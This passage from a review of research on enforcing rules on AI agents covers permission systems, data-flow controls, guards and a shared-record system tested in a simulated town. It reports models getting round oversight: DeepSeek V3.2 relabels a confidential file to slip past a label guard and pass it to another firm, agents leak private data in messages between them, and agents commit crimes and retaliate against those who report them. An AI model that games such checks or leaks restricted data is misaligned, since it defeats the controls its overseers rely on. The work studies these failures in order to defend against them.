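The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves agents that share resources to a second paper. Suppose two agencies' agents book parts of the trip from the same budget, using separate Airlocks, and €1,000 remains. Each agent could prove that a €900 booking fits, but together they would overspend by €800. A valid proof would have to allow for anything the other agent might spend in the meantime, so neither agent could book anything unless the family first gave each its own share. Ghoroghi's agents have the same problem when they draw on the spare capacity of one power line.

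Like a negotiated bargain, the contract also protects only the people who sign it, so an Airlock could enforce an agreement between the flour and sugar firms to divide the market. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest requiring approval or disclosure for some contracts before an Airlock enforces them.

But they don't say who would decide which contracts to permit. Anyone may host an Airlock, so if one host turned the two firms away, they could go to another. Outsiders would therefore need a representative with authority over every host, such as a competition regulator. The firms' customers couldn't do this, because they may never learn that the contract exists.

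### Fixed permissions

A more common approach is to give the agent a fixed set of permissions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system that checks each action against rules for what to allow and deny. The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language simple enough that the program can always reach a decision. The agent doesn't have to prove anything, so FORGE never blocks a safe action for lack of a proof.

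However, whoever writes the rules has to work out in advance which actions are safe. A limit of €600 a night would keep a three-night trip within €2,000, but it would also refuse a trip that costs €900 for the first night and €500 for each of the others, which totals only €1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if no program can decide in every case whether an action is safe, any fixed rule that never allows an unsafe action must refuse some safe ones.

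Fixed rules can be more flexible than this example suggests. A rule that refused any booking that took total spending above €2,000 would be just as flexible as a proof. Proofs offer more when the goal is easy to state but the safe actions are hard to list. For instance, it is easy to require a car not to crash, but hard to list every situation in which accelerating would lead to a crash. A proof about traffic would still have to assume limits on what other drivers might do, and choosing those limits was the main difficulty with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

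Most systems in commercial use are simpler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that the closest equivalents are the permission systems of the big cloud companies. Amazon's, for example, can restrict which groups of actions an agent may use. The survey also describes a gap between the policies organisations write and the controls applied when an agent uses a tool. Progent, a research system, narrows this gap by checking the details of every tool call.

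Permissions can also go out of date. A manager might approve the release of a document and then change their mind before the agent sends it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, carry out approved actions without rereading the approval. It proposes checking permission again when the action takes effect. Even a current approval may be a mistake. The permission monitor in *Agenra* (2026) has a core with proven properties, but it checks only that an approval exists and is unused, not whether the reviewer was right to give it.

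### Permissions that follow the data

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from a sequence of them. Suppose an agent preparing a summary for a firm's executives reads the salary spreadsheet, downloads industry figures from the web, and emails a summary of both to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each step, yet the email sends salary data outside the firm. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this permission laundering.

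Their remedy is to attach a list of permitted destinations to each piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists. If the salaries may appear only on a screen inside the firm, while the web figures may also go into emails, the summary gets

{screen} ∩ {screen, email} = {screen}

Further processing can shorten the list but never lengthen it. Anyone who wants to send the summary out needs a signed, single-use permission for that specific request.

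Jiang and colleagues tested the system on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks with five AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Without it, between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, at most 4.8% succeeded, and the models still completed at least 96% of the ordinary tasks.

The system can't trace the words in an agent's output to the files they came from, so it treats everything the agent writes after reading the salaries as if it contained them. In a set of difficult but harmless tasks, this caused wrongful refusals in 45% of cases. Resetting the restrictions between tasks reduced that to 20%.

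A more serious problem is that somebody has to describe what each tool reads and where it can send data. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) reports a test in which checks based on experts' descriptions blocked every attack. Checks based on naive descriptions blocked only 27.3% and let the agents complete only half of the harmless tasks. The paper also mentions a commercial system tested with up to 3,616 tools. If each description independently had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, a catalogue of that size would have a 97% chance of containing at least one. Other firms may also have reasons to describe their own tools misleadingly.

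Where the checks happen also matters. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, point out that a rule can weaken as agents summarise it and pass it on. For example, "Do not delete outside auth", where auth is the folder with the login code, may become "clean up irrelevant files". They replayed 4,979 recorded runs in which groups of agents handled private information. The table shows how often the agents leaked it.

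| Check | Leaks in the final answer | Leaks in messages between agents or shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% |
| Final answer only | 2.9% | 68.8% |
| Every message, memory entry and final answer | 2.9% | 4.6% |

A firm that read only the final answers would think it had almost solved the problem. But because these were recordings, they don't show whether agents would have found other ways to pass on the information once a filter started removing it.

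### A confidential file and a tempting outsider

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, the first paper from the POLIS research programme, compares prompts with guards that can block an action. In its main experiment, from August 2026, firm Alpha's planning agent needs a specialist to work on a confidential file. The file may not go to firm Beta without approval or an authorised clean-up.

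The planning agent got 10 points for passing the file to Beta's specialist and 9 for getting approval before passing it on. Keeping the work inside Alpha earned 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the run. Some runs let the agent summarise or relabel the file, which could change its visible label to show that Beta was allowed to have it, even though the original restriction still applied.

The experiment compared six treatments. Four AI models each worked through the same 96 situations under every treatment, which gave 384 runs per treatment.

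| Treatment | Information for the planning agent | Check on its actions | Violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | No restriction | None | 46 | 332 |
| Short prompt | A brief version of the rule | None | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed prompt | The full rule, including that relabelling the file doesn't lift the restriction | None | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed prompt with origin | The full rule and the file's original permission | None | 7 | 359 |
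| Label guard | A notice that a guard reads the file's current label | A guard that trusts the current label | 22 | 358 |
| Origin guard | A notice that a guard traces the original permission | A guard that accepts only the original permission and authorised changes to it | 0 | 367 |

The 46 violations in runs without a rule measure temptation, because those agents had no restriction to disobey. None occurred when the internal specialist was worth 10 points, but 20.8% of runs ended in a violation when it was worth 2.

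All 22 violations under the label guard happened in the 96 runs where an agent could change the label. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 noticed that the current label blocked the more valuable choice, so it relabelled the file and passed it to Beta. DeepSeek committed violations in 18 of its 24 such runs and Mistral Small 4 in four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini committed none. The prompt included which label the guard read but didn't suggest looking for a loophole. The researchers built the flaw in deliberately, so the results show how readily some models exploit such a flaw, but not how common such flaws are.

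### Two ways to reach zero

There were no violations with either the detailed prompt or the origin guard. The planning agents never tried to pass the file to Beta improperly when given the detailed prompt, but they tried in 51 runs with the origin guard, which blocked every attempt. After a refusal, the agent could choose another action, and it completed the task safely in 44 of those 51 runs and did not complete it in the other seven.

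The prompt worked because these models followed it. If Alpha switched to another model or deleted the paragraph, nothing would stop the transfer. The origin guard doesn't depend on the model. It blocks exactly what the experiment counts as a violation, so zero violations were guaranteed as long as every action passed through it.

The detailed prompt's zero violations in the main experiment also don't show that it is fully reliable. When the researchers reworded the tasks without changing their meaning, violations with the prompt rose to 1.7%, while violations with the origin guard stayed at zero. The main result of 0 in 384 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a firm whose agents handled 10,000 such files a day could see 100 violations among them.

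But the guard could have failed on any of the 51 attempts it had to stop. If an undiscovered flaw had let through one attempt in ten, about five files would have reached Beta. Adding the detailed prompt might have prevented the attempts altogether. It therefore makes sense to use both the guard and the prompt, and to count attempts as well as violations.

The detailed prompt worked much better than the simulated market's written ban on collusion, which had no reliable effect. One likely reason is that the prompt ruled out specific excuses, such as having summarised or translated the file, and specified what the agent should do instead. The agent also had less to lose by obeying, since it gave up only one point when it asked for approval, whereas the firms in the market would have had to give up a profitable arrangement.

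The experiment has other limits. One model made all the routing decisions in each run, and Beta's specialist never acted, because the simulation marked the task complete once a capable specialist received it. So the results don't show what would happen if Beta's agent pressed for the file or offered something in return. The prompts and guards also came with different information, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a written rule from that of a program that enforces it.

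The four models were mostly small and inexpensive, but larger ones had similar trouble with the label guard. In a further test of the highest-conflict situations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule in 25% of runs under that guard. None of the three models in this test broke it with the detailed prompt or the origin guard.

Alpha could use an origin guard on its own planning agent, since it controls the computers that the agent runs on. But once Beta has the file, even if the transfer was approved, Alpha's guard can't stop Beta's agent from passing it to a third firm. Preventing that would also require a guard on Beta's side and a record of the original permission that Beta can't edit. The two firms would have to find someone they both trust to run the guard and keep the record, or run the checks jointly.

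## A simulated town whose host may cheat

*Guardrails Between Agents*, by David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin, uses a simulated town to compare checks by a single host with checks that organisations run jointly. Ten language-model agents in the town work, talk, vote and can commit crimes. In the last of the paper's four studies, three organisations own the agents, and the organisation that runs the town may cheat.

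The town is a smaller copy of one built by Emergence AI. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran the original for 15 days with unenforced rules against theft, violence and arson. The ten agents committed no crimes when Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled them all, but they attacked each other and set fires when xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did. The Grok agents all died within four days, apparently because they ran out of energy. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin used a later Grok model for every agent in the smaller town because they wanted the hardest case.

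In their version, each agent takes one turn per game hour and chooses from 39 tools. Four of these are crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and setting fire to a building. Agents use up energy and buy more with the credits they earn at work.

All three researchers helped design CoordX, the system they tested. They fixed their hypotheses before each study, reported all 79 main runs and published the data, so they had little room to pick favourable results. But they also designed the town and the cheating that their system had to withstand.

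### A record that every organisation checks

Suppose an agent called Anchor tries to punch another agent. The request becomes an entry in a shared record, signed much like a request under Web Bot Auth, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. A fixed rule then determines whether the entry is valid. The strict rule in these studies rejects any entry that uses one of the four crime tools, and a rejected request never takes effect.

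*CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) explains how such rules work. In one example, several people must approve a document in order, and the rule rejects an approval from anyone except the next person on the list.

Each record identifies its rule by a cryptographic fingerprint that would change if one word of the rule changed, so nobody can alter the rule unnoticed. Every organisation runs the rule on its own computers. A rule can't use a clock or anything else outside the record, so organisations that can read the same entries always get the same result. The rule language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, so every check finishes.

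### Refusing crimes in advance

Study 1 consisted of 21 runs of the town, each lasting three game days. With no enforcement, the agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes per run. With signed actions but no rule to check them, the average was 8.7. The number of crimes varied so much between runs that this difference could easily be due to chance, and there is no obvious reason why signing actions would prevent crimes on its own.

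Under the strict rule, the agents committed no crimes in three runs of Study 1 and five of Study 2. The rule blocked 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. As with the origin guard on Alpha's confidential file, the design guarantees this result as long as the software works and every action passes through it. The result didn't require a shared record, since any honestly run program could have blocked the same four tools.

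Some runs in Study 1 allowed a limited number of each crime, based on Australian crime statistics. The agents never exceeded these limits, but in one run they used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. A rule that bans one harmful action may therefore also need to cover its likely substitutes.

### Penalising crimes afterwards

Studies 2 and 3 tested deterrence. Crimes took effect, but a victim or witness could report them, and an agent found guilty lost Influence, a score that determined its pay. To give agents a motive, the researchers made punching and intimidation raise Influence.

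A report could be proved by witnesses or by the shared record. With witnesses, a true report succeeded as often as police in New South Wales take legal action for that offence, for example 30% of the time for a punch and 49% for intimidation. With the shared record, a program looked up the signed entry, so every report that matched a crime succeeded. Each row in the table covers five runs, which lasted three game days in Study 2 and two in Study 3.

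| Study and arrangement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, penalties with witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| 2, penalties with the record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 3, penalties with witnesses | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| 3, penalties with the record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In Study 2, victims had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. Study 3 let them report from anywhere, which raised reports to about one for every three crimes. The shared record proved 92% of these reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. Most of this gap comes from the odds of success that the researchers chose for witnesses. An honest central log would have proved as many reports as the shared record.

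Better proof didn't stop the main offender, Anchor. In Study 3, Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one game hour.

Anchor's instructions, which were to "manufacture productive conflict" and use "physical confrontations", explain much of this. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. A fine can deter a van owner who tells a driver to speed, because the owner pays the fine and can change the instructions. In the town, the penalty fell only on Anchor, which couldn't change its instructions.

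The penalties were also too small. An agent gained 80 Influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. The researchers calculated the expected loss from a reporting rate of 0.33.

| Proof | Chance that a report succeeds | Expected cost | Average profit from the crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared record | 1 | 0.33 × 210 = 69 | 80 − 69 = 11 |
| Witnesses | 0.486 | 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 = 34 | 80 − 34 = 46 |

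In both cases, an agent could still expect to gain Influence from crime, so by Becker's condition one that cared only about Influence should have kept offending. For intimidation to lose Influence on average, victims would have had to report more than 38% of offences with the shared record, or more than 78% with witnesses. At the actual reporting rate, a penalty of 243 would have been just enough to remove the expected gain with the shared record. The experiment therefore doesn't show how Anchor would have responded if it could expect to lose Influence by offending.

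The other nine agents may have responded to enforcement. In Study 2 they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with penalties and witnesses, and nine with penalties and the record. Their prompts described the enforcement accurately, and when the record was used, the prompts included the warning that "a reported crime is always proven". This warning may have had more effect than the penalties themselves, since the nine agents received only three penalties in total in Study 3.

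Reporting a crime could also be dangerous. Offenders committed 61 crimes in Study 2 and 32 in Study 3 against agents that had reported them. The researchers describe these crimes as retribution, but some may not have been, because the agents that Anchor attacked most also had the most reason to report it. Still, reporting didn't protect them, and deterrence fails if victims stop reporting.

### Other evidence on whether penalties work

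Other experiments show that language models do respond to penalties, though not always in the intended direction. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to choose a printer toner supplier for a company. The law favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

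When the prompt included a legal requirement to use a certified supplier but no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always chose one. When the prompt added a $2,400 fine and a low chance of being caught, the model chose one only 34% of the time. When the fine was $7,200 and likely to be imposed, the model again complied every time. Becker's theory explains the effect of the large fine but not the small one, since adding a penalty should never make a violation more attractive. Okamoto and colleagues compare the small fine to an experiment in which day-care centres started fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

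Grok 4.1 Fast, the model from the original town, always complied when the prompt stated the rule as a requirement, with or without the small fine. When the prompt mentioned only that a regulation existed, adding the small fine reduced compliance from 60% to 8%. Telling the model that another company had been fined then raised it to 92%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The results suggest that Anchor's indifference to penalties came more from its instructions than from a general trait of Grok models.

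The severity of punishment can matter too. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models play 10,000 people with different backgrounds, each deciding whether to commit a crime such as shoplifting. With one of the models, Qwen2.5-72B, crime fell as the prompt described harsher punishments. But the model was imitating people, so the result may reflect what it has learned about human criminals and not how it would act as a firm's agent.

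In both of these experiments the models only read about punishments, whereas Anchor experienced them. Penalties that agents experience can work. Garra's pricing agents cut their prices sharply after a penalty that they saw only as lower profits. Those agents were told to make money, so the penalty set back their goal. An enforcer that doesn't know what a rival's agent is pursuing can't be sure that a fine will have any effect.

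A sanction can work regardless of the agent's goals. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes penalties that take away an agent's tools, memory or access to other agents. Removing Anchor's ability to punch after its first proven offence would have prevented further punches, whatever Anchor wanted. This too is prevention, but it starts only after somebody has been hurt.

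### A dishonest host

Study 4 divided the agents among three organisations. C owned four, including Anchor, and A and B owned three each. In half of the runs, C hosted the town, and C's software decided which actions to refuse, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other half, each organisation checked every action itself against the shared record.

The researchers ran both arrangements with C behaving honestly and with C cheating. C's cheating followed a script with three parts:

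- C let its own agents commit crimes.
- C deleted those crimes from its log.
- Every four game hours, one of C's agents falsely accused an agent of A or B of intimidation.

The table gives the totals from five runs of each version.

| Arrangement | Crimes by C's agents | Crime attempts refused | False accusations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C hosts honestly | 0 | 69 | None made |
| C hosts and cheats | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
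| Shared record, C honest | 0 | 88 | None made |
| Shared record, C cheats | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest host worked as well as the shared record. When the host, C, was dishonest, it failed completely and rejected all 42 genuine complaints, including 15 from its own agents. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation.

Commercial hosts may have reasons to favour some agents, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. But the researchers wrote these tricks in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how often a host would cheat or whether an AI agent would think of them.

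The agents of A and B did little to protect themselves. They filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the researchers had expected them to stop complaining when their complaints achieved nothing, or to retaliate. They attacked C's agents no more often than under an honest host, and nobody proposed removing one of C's agents from the town, although the rules allowed it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* describes a similar failure to adapt in small Qwen models. In a repeated game where people gradually reduced their contributions to a common fund, the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

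*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes an option between an unchecked host and a fully shared record: a central coordinator that participants can hold to account. Participants sign their messages, fingerprints link the log entries, and an outside service holds evidence of what the log contained. C could still have let Anchor punch people, but it would have had more trouble deleting the evidence, and it couldn't have produced a signed entry to support a false accusation. That might be enough when victims can take the host to court, but it wouldn't help where the first crime does irreparable harm.

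### One cheating organisation and two

The shared record withstood C's cheating because of two voting rules. An action took effect only if every organisation except the acting agent's owner accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's owner found the signed entry for the crime.

C therefore had no vote on its own agents' actions. When Anchor tried to punch someone, C's software marked the request as valid, but A and B both refused it. When C falsely accused one of A's agents, B found no entry for the crime, so the accusation failed.

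The study didn't test what would happen if B and C colluded against A, but the voting rules provide the answer.

| Attempt | C alone | B and C together |
|---|---|---|
| Have one of C's agents punch somebody | Fails, because A and B refuse | Fails, because A refuses |
| Have a false accusation against A's agent accepted | Fails, because B finds no crime | Succeeds |
| Block a true report against C's agent | Fails, because C has no vote | Succeeds, because B denies finding the entry |
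| Block a lawful action by A's agent | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A single honest organisation can thus stop every crime that the strict rule covers, even if the other two collude, but it can't protect its agents from false accusations by both of them. The rule could prevent this by making accusers produce the signed entry for everyone to check. B and C can say that they found an entry signed by A's agent, but they can't forge the signature, so their accusation would fail.

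The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness, because a single dishonest organisation could exploit it. C could reject every request from A's agents, including requests to go to work, and the agents would eventually run out of credits and then energy. B would know that the requests were valid, since it runs the same rule, but it couldn't overrule C. C's script didn't include this trick.

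Suppose instead that any two of the three organisations could approve an action. C could no longer block A alone, but B and C could approve a punch together. With only three members, no voting threshold prevents both problems. With five members and three votes required, two dishonest organisations could neither approve a crime nor block a lawful action, but three could do both. The members' independence matters more than their number, because three subsidiaries of one company could easily act as a bloc.

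All of this assumes that somebody honestly counts the votes and carries out the result. In Study 4 the researchers' program did so, and the agents could not attack it. If C controlled that program, it could ignore the refusals from A and B. They would still have proof of what C had done, but only after the building had burned down.

### What the rule can't judge

A rule can detect a request to punch somebody because the request uses the punching tool, but it can't detect whether a permitted message is misleading. If Anchor told a neighbour that another agent was planning to rob it, the record would prove who sent the message but not whether the claim was true.

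Some lies can be checked later. In the original town, Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag suspicious statements and compared them with the town's records. This could expose an agent that claimed to have no credits when its account contained some. Lies about motives are harder to expose. The most damaging attack in Ng and Shen's simulated market combined such lies with large numbers of bait offers. Over 50 rounds of a single run with this attack, honest agents made 1,367 trades with each other, compared with 1,912 in a run with simple cheats.

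Two agents that share a budget are a problem here, as they were for separate Airlocks. Hyland-Wood and colleagues explain that a rule can depend only on an entry's own history, which doesn't include what another agent does at the same moment. If two agents spend the same money simultaneously, both entries can pass, and the record then shows that the money was spent twice. This may be tolerable for a debt that the parties can settle later, but not if the agents have overloaded a power line. The town's strict rule avoided the problem because it banned the four crimes regardless of what else was happening.

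Before these checks can begin, the organisations must agree on a rule and on the software that interprets it. In the town, the researchers decided this for all of them, and four of the 39 tools were easy to classify as crimes. The researchers didn't measure how much honest agents lose when a rule blocks useful actions. Real firms would have to argue about rules that might do so, for instance over where hard bargaining becomes intimidation. They would also have to let every member keep a copy of every entry, which competitors may be reluctant to do. A firm that rejects the terms can stay out, and the members then can't use the record to control its agents.
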